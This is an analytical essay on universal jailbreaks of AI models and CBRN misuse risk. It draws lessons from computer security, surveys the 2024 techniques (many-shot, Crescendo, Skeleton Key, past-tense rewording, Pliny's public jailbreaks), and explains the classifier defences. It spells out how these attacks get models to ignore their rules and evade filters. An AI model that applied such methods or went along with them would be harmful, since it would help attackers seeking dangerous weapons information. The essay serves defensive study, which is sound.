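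People who don't need the model may still find it useful, though. According to a summary of a *New York Times* analysis by the Greek outlet Enikos, some of the suspicious requests to Anthropic's models appear to have come from state laboratories. In the same article, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judges that today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk.

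### How many steps need a bypass

Participants in the laboratory trial's AI group averaged 23 prompts a day and attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to about 850 prompts per person. This fits the premise that novices need help at many points.

Most of those questions, however, were presumably about ordinary laboratory work. An AI model will tell any biology student how to keep cells alive, with no jailbreak needed. In the pⁿ model, n should count only the steps where the attacker needs the AI model and has to get past its safeguards, and that number may be much smaller than 850 or even 50. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. Either the safeguards of 2025 were easy to get past or they did not cover most of what these novices wanted to know.

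Public sources shorten the list further. The group with only the internet finished the core tasks about as often as the group with AI, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Practice also shortens the list. Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the basic skills.

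The reply is that anything a novice can get from YouTube or practice is not uplift, so it doesn't matter whether the model supplies it. Only the steps the novice still can't complete matter. If there are ten of them, each needing a separate bypass, an attacker with a 0.9 chance of success at each gets through all ten about 35% of the time, and a more reliable universal jailbreak would help a great deal. If there is only one, it would have hardly any advantage over a narrow jailbreak. The trials don't establish which case is closer to the truth for a real weapon, and neither will test lists made of ordinary biology questions.

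### Reliable and detailed answers

The premises about reliability and detail have better support, from the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis of the same trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on one part of the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. A person or a model can solve this part entirely on a computer.

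Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. In the original analysis, 56 of them counted as having requested the right ones, but many had requested other pieces along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

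Hong and colleagues found that models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for cloning, and many participants evidently went ahead with wrong choices. This supports the premise that novices cannot check answers. The contrast with cell culture supports the premise about detail. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while cloning depended on naming exactly the right fragments and reagents.

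"Reliable" has two meanings in the argument. A jailbreak is reliable if it gets past the safeguards every time, and a model is reliable if its answers are true. A universal jailbreak doesn't make the model's answers true, and false answers were part of what held back the novices in the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and handle badly written prompts better. If these improvements carry over to laboratory work, jailbreaking a model is more useful to a novice now than it was in 2025.

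Novices also have some ways to check the answers they get. In the trial, they could send their plasmids for sequencing and learn within a day whether the DNA was right. Someone with a laboratory and enough time can find errors by experiment, and Zhang and colleagues let their participants compare answers from several models. These checks are slow and don't help much with steps that an attacker can't safely rehearse, but they mean that a novice can recover from some wrong answers. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats a single failure as the end of the project.

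### When one answer is enough

A virologist who can do everything except one step needs only one answer, so n is 1 in the formula and a narrow jailbreak is as useful to her as a universal one. The jailbreak may not need to be reliable either, because she can try repeatedly and recognise the right answer. A defence that works by making long chains of bypasses unlikely therefore gives no protection against her.

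A single correct answer about which pieces and method to use might have doubled the novices' success rate at cloning. Of the 29 participants who started with the right pieces and method, 41% succeeded. If all 60 had started that way and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a generous estimate, since those who chose correctly may already have been more capable. The answer would have helped less with the whole sequence of tasks, because most participants also failed at virus production.

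People who want to build a weapon and lack only one step must be rare, and an expert can usually look elsewhere for that step. The one missing step may also turn out to be weeks of troubleshooting, in which each failed experiment raises a new question and the expert again needs many answers. The case of the single missing step is therefore less likely, but it is still serious, because a skilled attacker who gets the missing piece is much more likely to succeed than a novice who gets fifty pieces. For a few exceptionally dangerous pieces of information, then, the argument from long tasks and inexpert users gives no reason to tolerate even a narrow jailbreak.

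The argument is weaker still for cyberattacks, though Sharma and colleagues made it only for CBRN weapons. An attacker can often check an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, by running it on a test machine, which takes much less expertise than judging a laboratory protocol. One previously unknown flaw in widely used software can also expose many systems at once, so the attacker may want only one answer from the model.

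To damage a power grid, an attacker who has found a flaw must still get into the network, move through it unnoticed, reach the control systems and know what to do there. A novice would need help with most of this, much as in biology. But current models can carry out long sequences of actions by themselves, so an attacker may need to get the model to comply only once, at the start, without writing the other forty-nine requests. Safeguards can still check what the model does at each step, which gives them many chances to stop it. But pⁿ falls quickly only if those checks fail independently, and a jailbreak that keeps working through the whole task, as UK AISI's did against GPT-5.5, defeats them together.

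## What computer security learned about reusable attacks

Security engineers use the term "class break" for an attack that breaks every system of the same kind rather than just one. Bruce Schneier explains the difference with door locks in *Class Breaks* (2017), an essay on his blog Schneier on Security. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a burglar must start again with each new lock. If a hotel's electronic locks share a design flaw, an attacker may be able to make one key card that opens every door. The attacker can also publish the software that makes the card, so people with no skill can open the doors too.

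Class breaks are worse in software than in mechanical locks because repeating them takes almost no effort. A reader replied under the essay that mechanical locks have shared weaknesses too, since liquid nitrogen and a hammer will break any padlock. That attack is harder to repeat because a thief has to carry the nitrogen to each padlock.

Schneier compares ordinary break-ins to house fires, which hit a few homes a year, and class breaks to floods, which hit the whole neighbourhood or nobody. An attacker, unlike a flood, looks for the weak point and keeps using it until somebody fixes it. Universal jailbreaks resemble class breaks in most of these ways.

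### The DVD break and renewable keys

In copy protection, engineers call this problem "break once, run everywhere". Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the electronics industry added the Content Scramble System (CSS) at the last minute. Ross Anderson recounts in *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of his security textbook, that American export rules limited the keys to 40 bits and that poor design cut their effective length to 16. An attacker had about 65,000 possibilities to try instead of a trillion. Every player also held all the keys it would ever need, so breaking one player could expose every disc.

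In the autumn of 1999, an anonymous programmer extracted the decryption method from a poorly secured software player. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, helped turn it into DeCSS, a free program that decrypted DVDs. Anderson credits Johansen with the reverse engineering, but a Norwegian appeals court found that he had written the graphical interface. The interface was important because it let people with no programming knowledge decrypt DVDs. When the industry's lawyers won injunctions against sites that hosted the code, people spread it on foreign websites, on T-shirts and in songs.

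The designers of CSS had planned for leaked keys: studios were meant to be able to make new discs that a compromised manufacturer's players could not read. *Self-Protecting Digital Content* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2003) reports that poor cryptography let attackers get round this defence. Consumers would not have accepted the new discs anyway, since nobody who owned a player from that manufacturer could have watched them. By then, repairing CSS would have made every existing DVD player obsolete. The paper concludes that designers should expect breaks and build systems that can recover from them.

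The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used renewable keys. If a player's key leaked, the studios could encrypt new discs so that the leaked key would not open them. AACS LA, the body that licenses the system, told owners of the affected software players to get new keys through an online update.

The Princeton CITP blog post *AACS Updated, Broken Again* describes how this worked in 2007. The first discs that rejected the leaked keys were due about three months after the first player key appeared online, partly because manufacturers had a right to ninety days' notice. Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* explains that manufacturers also had to restructure their software, because attackers could otherwise have found the new keys by repeating the same analysis. Days before the new discs' official release, SlySoft updated its copying program to copy them. The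 company had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the studios had blacklisted the others.

Pay-TV operators eventually did better. They kept their secrets in replaceable smartcards, but pirates cloned each new card within months, and replacing everyone's card more than once a year cost too much. By mid-1995 Sky TV was losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards. Anderson describes one effective response, in which operators broadcast small programs that ran correctly only on genuine cards. Later the operators built secret algorithms into the chips, so that only a handful of laboratories could still break the cards, and took the main pirates to court.

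An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can respond faster than either industry could, because it can change a classifier for all users at once. A developer that releases a model's weights is more like the makers of DVD players, because it cannot recall the copies. SlySoft's tactic could still work against a model on the developer's servers, because an attacker who has found several universal jailbreaks can use one and hold back the rest.

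Renewing the keys also does nothing about material that has already leaked. In 2002 Peter Biddle defended Palladium, Microsoft's planned secure vault for PCs, by arguing that breaking into one machine would not reveal the secrets on another. David Wagner (2002) replied on a cryptography mailing list that if the vault holds a new song, breaking into one machine is enough, because the song can then spread around the world. Similarly, an attacker who gets a harmful answer through a one-off bypass can share the answer even though the bypass cannot be reused. One-off bypasses are therefore more dangerous when many attackers need the same information than when each needs help with their own failed experiment.

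### What it costs to repeat an attack

Most people neglect basic security precautions, yet most escape harm. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains this by the attackers' need to make a profit. A criminal who wants money will attack only if the average gain is greater than the cost, and the cost depends heavily on whether the attack can be repeated cheaply. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then:

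scalable attack: C(2N) ≪ 2 × C(N)

non-scalable attack: C(N) ∝ N

Suppose a spammer spends $10,000 on setting up and $1 on every thousand messages, and one recipient in 100,000 loses $2,000 to him. A million messages cost $11,000 and bring in $20,000. Two million cost $12,000 and bring in $40,000, so doubling the attack roughly triples the profit, from $9,000 to $28,000. Another criminal spends $100 researching each victim and succeeds with one in twenty. Doubling the number of victims doubles his costs, and each success has to bring in more than $2,000 before he makes any profit. (The figures are invented.)

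Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), concludes that the second criminal must concentrate on unusually valuable victims and needs a way to recognise them. Recognising them is hard. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in twenty attempts, he has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing bank passwords from dogs' names. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

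Herley uses this to decide which attacks defenders can neglect. Everyone has to defend against scalable attacks, so defenders can look for attacks to neglect only among the non-scalable ones, especially those with few profitable targets. He criticises the traditional view that a defender must block every attack, because it implies that any incomplete defence is worthless and gives no guidance on what to do first.

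His reasoning is close to the AI developers' case for stopping universal jailbreaks and tolerating some one-off bypasses. He also suggests making scalable attacks non-scalable. His example is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles the positions of a program's parts in memory so that an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. Blocking universal jailbreaks should have a similar effect, since attackers would have to put effort into finding a new jailbreak for each request. This works only if they can't easily automate the search.

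### Deciding which flaws to fix first

Large organisations have more known software flaws than they can fix promptly. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) discusses four tools they use to decide which flaws to fix first. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, maintains a catalogue of exploited flaws.

| Tool | What it provides | What it misses |
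|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A severity score from 0 to 10 | Whether anyone is exploiting the flaw |
| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | The probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | How important the affected system is to its owner |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue | A list of flaws that attackers have exploited | Exploitation that nobody has confirmed |
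| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | A decision tree that leads to an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting | Anything absent from the data fed into it, which are often incomplete |

Suppose a hospital's computers have two unpatched flaws. One has a CVSS severity score of 9.8 but affects a test machine with no internet connection, and nobody is known to have exploited it. The other scores 7.5 and affects the public mail server, and criminals are already exploiting it elsewhere. If the hospital followed CVSS scores alone, it would fix the test machine first. If it used SSVC, it would fix the mail server first, because it would ask whether attackers are exploiting each flaw, whether they can reach the affected system, whether they can automate the attack and how much damage it would do.

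Resilient Cyber, whose author has long criticised the misuse of CVSS, cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the third version of EPSS let organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. This is possible because attackers exploit only a small minority of published flaws. The KEV catalogue gives a minimum for that share, since it lists only confirmed cases and misses some that a commercial catalogue includes. CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines for federal agencies with SSVC.

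AI developers also have to choose which weaknesses to fix first, and Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. Developers also have reason to consider whether an attack can be automated, as SSVC does, because an attack that runs without skilled effort can do more harm than one that needs an expert each time.

But AI developers lack the evidence that makes EPSS useful. It draws on more than 1,400 features of software flaws and on companies' records of real attacks. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted biological attacks, so developers can't use them to estimate which jailbreaks would lead to one. Herley advises defenders to prioritise attacks that clearly succeed in practice, but developers who followed that advice for biological weapons would not build defences until after the first attack. They therefore have to judge mainly by how bad the outcome could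 be, an approach that worked poorly for ordinary software flaws.

### How jailbreaks differ from software flaws

A programmer who forgot to limit the length of an input can add the limit, which removes the bug from every machine that installs the update. A jailbreak rarely has such an exact fix, because reworded versions may still work after the patch, and the patch may also block some harmless requests.

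According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't establish how hard a bypass is to find or how many requests it unlocks, and developers try to change both when they concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Ordinary software is somewhat similar. Programmers can fix a particular SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a web form, but they have never eliminated such attacks.

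The N in Herley's formula counts victims, whereas someone building a weapon has one project and makes many requests. A reusable jailbreak spreads the effort of finding it over those requests, much as a spammer spreads his setup costs over his messages. The spammer in the example made money even though his message failed with 99,999 out of every 100,000 people, because each message cost him so little. But a novice who needs help at every step also needs the jailbreak to work reliably.

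Herley's reasons for neglecting some attacks apply less well to catastrophic misuse. He limits his argument to criminals who want money, and he accepts that a defender can't neglect any attack if the asset is infinitely valuable. Someone who wants to cause mass deaths may attempt an attack that could never make a profit, so a developer can't use expected profits to work out which attacks will never happen. Such a person still has limited time, money and skill, so making jailbreaks require more of these should stop some attempts.

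The fact that most people escape most attacks is also much less reassuring when the harm could be catastrophic. Losses from fraud add up victim by victim, so a defence that protects nearly everyone prevents most of them. With a contagious pathogen, one successful attacker could harm millions of people, none of whom would have been worth attacking individually, so a developer could stop 99% of would-be attackers and still fail to prevent the catastrophe.

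Mass attacks also give defenders a warning, because nobody can send millions of phishing messages unnoticed. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, the developer can see it and try to block it. A small group that keeps one to itself might send only a few hundred requests over several weeks, among the millions a popular model receives. Developers can't count on noticing that group, so they have to look for universal jailbreaks themselves before anyone uses them.

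## Reusable jailbreak techniques published in 2024 and the developers' responses

Between April and July 2024, researchers at Anthropic, Microsoft and the Swiss university EPFL published four jailbreak techniques that worked on several companies' models. Over the same period, an anonymous enthusiast known as Pliny the Liberator was posting jailbreaks on social media. Some of these techniques are now standard examples. Kumari's newspaper guide *Explained*, from November 2026, still describes Crescendo, one of Microsoft's two. Developers tried several kinds of fix and published some of the results, which give some evidence of how well each kind worked.

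### Many-shot jailbreaking

At the start of 2023, a chat model could read about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, roughly the length of a long essay. By the spring of 2024, some could read a million, the length of several long novels. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, published on 2 April 2024, reported that this larger capacity had created a weakness. Models pick up patterns from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. If the prompt contains enough invented examples of an assistant answering forbidden questions, the model tends to answer the next one too.

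The technique worked across models and topics. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 but 256 worked consistently. Around 128 were enough to make models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral give undesirable answers to a questionnaire about malevolent personality traits. The examples could be about different topics from the attacker's question, as long as they were varied, so an attacker didn't need to know any of the information they were after. The paper suggests that a long and varied enough prompt could be universal.

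The attack grew stronger with the number of examples according to a power law:

−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and P is the probability of the harmful answer. The researchers averaged the left-hand side over many requests, and it shrinks as the attack gets stronger because P rises. C reflects how well the model resists at the start, α how fast it learns from the examples, and K the resistance that remains however many examples the attacker adds. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also found a power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from Meta.

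Anthropic tried more refusal training, including training on the attack itself. This raised C but left α almost unchanged. If K were zero and α were 0.5 (an invented value), training that doubled C would mean the attacker needed four times as many examples for the same result, such as 1,024 instead of 256. Anthropic acknowledged that training had only delayed the jailbreak. Combining the technique with another jailbreak could also reduce the number of examples needed.

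A shorter limit on inputs would have prevented the attack, but Anthropic did not want to take long inputs away from ordinary users. It had more success changing the prompt before the model read it. In one test on requests involving deception, the attack worked 61% of the time. Adding sample refusals to the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while adding a warning before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured how much the warning would interfere with ordinary use.

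### Crescendo and Skeleton Key

Microsoft's paper on the Crescendo jailbreak came out on the same day as Anthropic's announcement, according to SC Media's *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*. The paper, *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), describes a conversation that starts with a harmless question and gradually escalates, building on the model's own replies. It reports high success rates on chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic.

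The Crescendo jailbreak exposed a weakness in safeguards that judge one message at a time. Microsoft explains in *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* that its filters missed the attack because no single message was a threat. The model didn't detect anything unusual either, because each request asked for only a little more than the model had already written. The attack usually took fewer than ten exchanges.

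The researchers also built a program that uses a second model to write the messages. According to SC Media, it got four models, including GPT-4, to produce election misinformation and profane rants in every attempt. Neither task requires the technical accuracy of a correct laboratory protocol. Crescendo also would not count under OpenAI's bounty rules, because each request needs its own conversation and only the method can be reused.

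Microsoft applied its existing filters to the whole conversation and found that this alone significantly weakened Crescendo. It also added AI Watchdog, a separate model trained on examples of attacks. Microsoft argues that a separate system avoids being influenced by the attacker's instructions. That is too optimistic as a general rule, since Boundary Point Jailbreaking later defeated separate classifiers, but the attacker still has to get past two systems instead of one.

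Microsoft disclosed Skeleton Key on 26 June 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft details threat from new AI jailbreaking method*. The technique exposed a different weakness, which was that models let users amend the rules the models were supposed to follow. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* reports that an affected model would then answer direct requests, adding a warning where it would previously have refused. In Microsoft's tests in April and May, seven models from six companies complied fully on subjects ranging from bioweapons to self-harm, though Microsoft did not say how many requests it had tried. Still, by Microsoft's description, Skeleton Key was closer to a universal jailbreak than Crescendo was, because the attacker did not need to disguise each request.

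GPT-4 mostly resisted, but the newer GPT-4o did not. GPT-4 complied only when the attempt was in the system message, which contains the app developer's instructions and which ordinary users usually can't change. Microsoft took this as evidence that it helps if a model can distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's.

Microsoft updated its own assistants and used Prompt Shields, its input filter, to block the attack on models it hosts for customers. It also recommended clearer system messages, output filters and monitoring for repeated abuse. Microsoft sells several of these tools, and the post gives no figures for how well they worked.

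### Rewording requests in the past tense

In July 2024, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that many models would answer a harmful request if it was reworded to ask how people had done something in the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests this way, up to 20 times each, and counted a success if any version drew a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B.

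Some of this success came from repeated attempts, which are an attack technique in their own right, but a single attempt worked on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The results also depended on the grader, because a second grading model put GPT-4o's overall success rate at 65%.

Future-tense versions worked less well, especially on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where they succeeded only 5% of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the refusal examples used in training may have included more questions about the future than about the past, or that models treat questions about the past as less harmful.

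As a possible fix, they also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, then tested it on harmful requests that were not in the training data.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attacks that succeeded | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
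| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training could stop the past-tense attack, but only with many more refusals of harmless requests. The researchers thought more data would improve this trade-off. Even then, the training would protect only against requests phrased in the past tense.

They later tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and the attack still worked on 78% of the requests. Many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much, so the figure probably overstates the danger. The input filters OpenAI had added to its o1 models blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense versions, so the filters were sensitive to wording too.

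### Jailbreaks that Pliny posted publicly

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Pliny used OpenAI's tool for customising ChatGPT to build a public version that ignored the model's restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* reports that this version swore and gave instructions for making napalm. OpenAI removed it within hours. Removing a custom version stops people using it but doesn't by itself change the underlying model.

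GPT-4o mini was the first model that OpenAI trained with an "instruction hierarchy", which is meant to make a model follow the system message more closely. The change targeted much the same weakness that Skeleton Key exploited. By 19 July 2024, Pliny had got the model to disregard a system message that told it to translate text into French. Simon Willison, a programmer who recorded the example on his blog, concluded that the instruction hierarchy was "not quite there yet". The output was harmless, but an attacker could use the same weakness to override a rule against giving dangerous advice.

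### Whom to tell, and when

Anthropic confidentially told researchers at universities and rival companies about many-shot jailbreaking before publishing. It wanted help finding a fix and hoped to encourage companies to share such findings. It also expected someone else to discover such a simple method soon, and it thought the models of the day did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks.

Microsoft told other developers about Crescendo soon after discovering it, and about Skeleton Key before publication. Andriushchenko and Flammarion released their code and the successful jailbreaks with their paper, which also described the training fix. The public could use Pliny's customised ChatGPT while the jailbreak still worked.

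With ordinary software, advance notice lets the maker prepare a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. Anthropic had no complete patch to share, so its notice gave rivals time to prepare only partial defences. Immediate public posting gives developers no time to prepare and makes the attack available to everyone at once, though it does show developers what they have to block.

The case for publishing has weakened since 2024. Anil and colleagues wrote that the benefits "currently" outweighed the risks, partly because few people were yet using models in high-stakes settings. Models are more capable now, so publishing a working universal jailbreak could do more harm. Private reports, including those that developers began paying for through bounties in 2024, avoid most of this danger, but outsiders then have to trust the developer's account of what it fixed.

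### Why fixing one wording was not enough

The 2024 techniques exploited abilities that developers can't simply remove, because a useful model has to learn from examples, keep track of a long conversation, accept instructions and answer questions about history. Developers can train a model to refuse particular misuses, but they can't easily predict how far that training will generalise. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal training tends to generalise to other languages, yet it failed to generalise to the past tense.

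The past-tense study also tested suffixes of the kind that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. This known attack worked on only 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while the new past-tense wording worked on 65% by the same grader's count.

Many-shot jailbreaking shows the same problem within a single technique. When Anil and colleagues changed the layout or language of the examples, the attack still grew stronger at about the same rate as examples were added, and the changes appeared to make it more effective overall. A filter built to detect the original layout would therefore have missed versions that were at least as dangerous.

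A bookshop might have a chatbot that must not reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. The shop can train the chatbot to refuse when a customer asks who did it, but the customer may instead ask who gets arrested in the last chapter. If a second program checks each reply for the murderer's name, the shop doesn't have to anticipate every question. The check can still fail, such as when the customer asks for the name in code. It may also block a harmless reply about another book with a character of the same name.

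Dangerous chemistry is much harder to recognise than a name, so the second program has to be a trained classifier, but the principle is the same. An attacker can reword a question almost without limit but eventually needs the information in a usable form, which a filter on the answers may catch. After Skeleton Key, Microsoft recommended filtering both inputs and outputs as a defence against a broad range of techniques. The o1 results are another reason for developers not to rely on screening requests alone.

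### The same techniques against newer models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with safe-completion, a method that focuses on keeping the output safe rather than on refusing requests. Within a day, the security company Tenable claimed to have obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail in four prompts, using a technique similar to Crescendo (SC Media, *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*). However, *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) found that Crescendo almost always failed against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

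The results are compatible. Tenable needed only one success, on a crude weapon. The 2026 paper used Crescendo as a baseline for its own method, so there was little reason to optimise it. The paper also found that Crescendo did moderately well against weaker models on hacking but collapsed on biological, chemical and nuclear requests, which developers guard most closely.

Broader tests suggest that gradual, adaptive attacks still work quite often. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models using five families of attack, including Crescendo-style escalation. Success rates ranged from about 8% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on cut Grok's rate roughly in half. Rates were 11% to 16% on Claude models and nearly 25% on GPT-5.4, compared with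 low single digits for both when the attacker sent only one message.

The best-defended models do much better against reusable prompts. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, such as Crescendo, so its results don't contradict Cisco's.

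Some developers have not blocked even well-known attacks. In 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, from May 2026, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but that a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked on it unchanged.

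*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found a similar gap that November in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests. With one short piece of text, reused unchanged for every request, it complied with up to 99.4%, and the text worked in every field tested.

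## Classifiers built to stop universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's researchers first trained the model to refuse jailbreaks that had already worked, but this training did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. Sharma and colleagues therefore developed Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in January 2025. Separate classifiers screen the main model's inputs and outputs, while the model itself stays unchanged.

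### Turning written rules into training data

The "constitution" is a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. The published example covers chemical weapons. Its forbidden topics include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading suppliers' checks on orders. Its permitted topics include school chemistry, medicines and cooking. They also include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging identity documents, because this classifier is meant to block only content about chemical weapons.

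The list of permitted topics helps security as well as convenience. Including it made the classifiers more than 40% more robust. If a classifier confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry, the developer has to raise the blocking threshold to let harmless requests through, and more attacks also get through.

Anthropic turned the lists into training examples in several steps:

1. A helpful-only model wrote requests covering the topics on both lists.
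2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. A language model removed any accidental refusals, which would have made the training data worse.
4. Anthropic translated and paraphrased the examples, varied the system message and wrapped requests in known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes.
5. Anthropic added harmless material from contractors, to reduce false positives.

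A request about buying a restricted chemical might appear in the classifier's training data once in French, once in a role-play and once at the end of a many-shot prompt, each time labelled "harmful". The classifier should then learn to recognise the subject regardless of how the request is presented.

For an early prototype, Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The company left these attacks out when training the later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden topics and made the training data noisy.

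The method's main practical advantage is speed. A developer can cover a new danger or close a gap by editing the list and generating new data, rather than collecting examples by hand.

### How the two classifiers work

The input classifier is a language model that receives the user's whole request within a set of instructions and predicts the next words, which label the request as harmful or not. Anthropic got better results when it started from a model with no chat or safety training. A safety-trained model has already learned a broad definition of harm, and may flag every discussion of explosives when the classifier's list of forbidden content covers only some of them.

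The output classifier's task is harder because users expect to see an answer as the model writes it. After every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops.

In training, the classifier sees complete answers, each with a single label: y is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is:

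loss = λ × L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here pₜ is the classifier's estimate after token t, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is small when the estimate is close to the label and grows steeply when the classifier is confidently wrong. The first term trains the classifier to keep predicting ordinary text, which helps keep it from fitting the training examples too closely, and λ sets that term's weight.

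The simplest choice for pₜ is the classifier's raw score at that token, sₜ. But this doesn't match how the filter works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer. The cumulative-maximum variant uses the highest score so far:

pₜ = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ)

Suppose a harmless answer gets raw scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 on its first three tokens. If the loss uses raw scores, the false alarm at the second token adds about 1.6, and the third token adds only 0.2. If the loss uses the cumulative maximum, the estimate stays at 0.8, so the third token and every later one add at least 1.6 as well. This penalty trains the classifier to raise its score only when the evidence is good.

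Training on the cumulative maximum of the scores adjusts the classifier only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Anthropic therefore started with raw scores and shifted gradually to the cumulative maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

A filter that stops an answer midway may already have let the dangerous part through. To check this, Anthropic cut off each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it and had a language model judge whether the text up to that point was harmful. In a set of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the model judged 117 of the truncated answers to be harmful.

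### Why this makes a reusable attack difficult

An attacker who wants to reuse a jailbreak method has to get each new request past the input classifier and each full answer past the output classifier, and the answer still has to be detailed enough to use. These demands conflict because heavy disguises tend to increase the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when jailbroken.

An attacker could use a cipher as a universal jailbreak, because the same cipher works for any question and the output classifier may be unable to decode the model's answers. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, whatever the subject. It also instructed the classifier to treat unintelligible conversations as harmful.

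Attackers can still reword a question to sound innocent, but they usually need new wording for each question, and the answer may become less useful. The classifiers are therefore better suited to stopping reusable methods than every bypass.

Sharma and colleagues roughly estimate how much this protection helps, based on the results of their most successful human attacker. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They also assume that the classifiers leave 60% of answers fully detailed and make the rest half-detailed. The chance of completing one step then falls from 95% to 77%. The chance of completing a fifty-step task falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

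This calculation has the same weaknesses as the pⁿ model, so the fifty-step figure is probably far too optimistic. The one-step figure is more informative, and it shows that someone who needs only one answer loses very little under the same assumptions.

### What the automated tests found

Anthropic built its main automated test from ten chemical-weapons questions. To make the prompts, it combined published jailbreaks, attacks from its own red-teamers and changes such as ciphers and translations. It kept only the prompts that got harmful answers from a helpful-only model. The test used 5,681 attempts based on techniques absent from the classifiers' training data.

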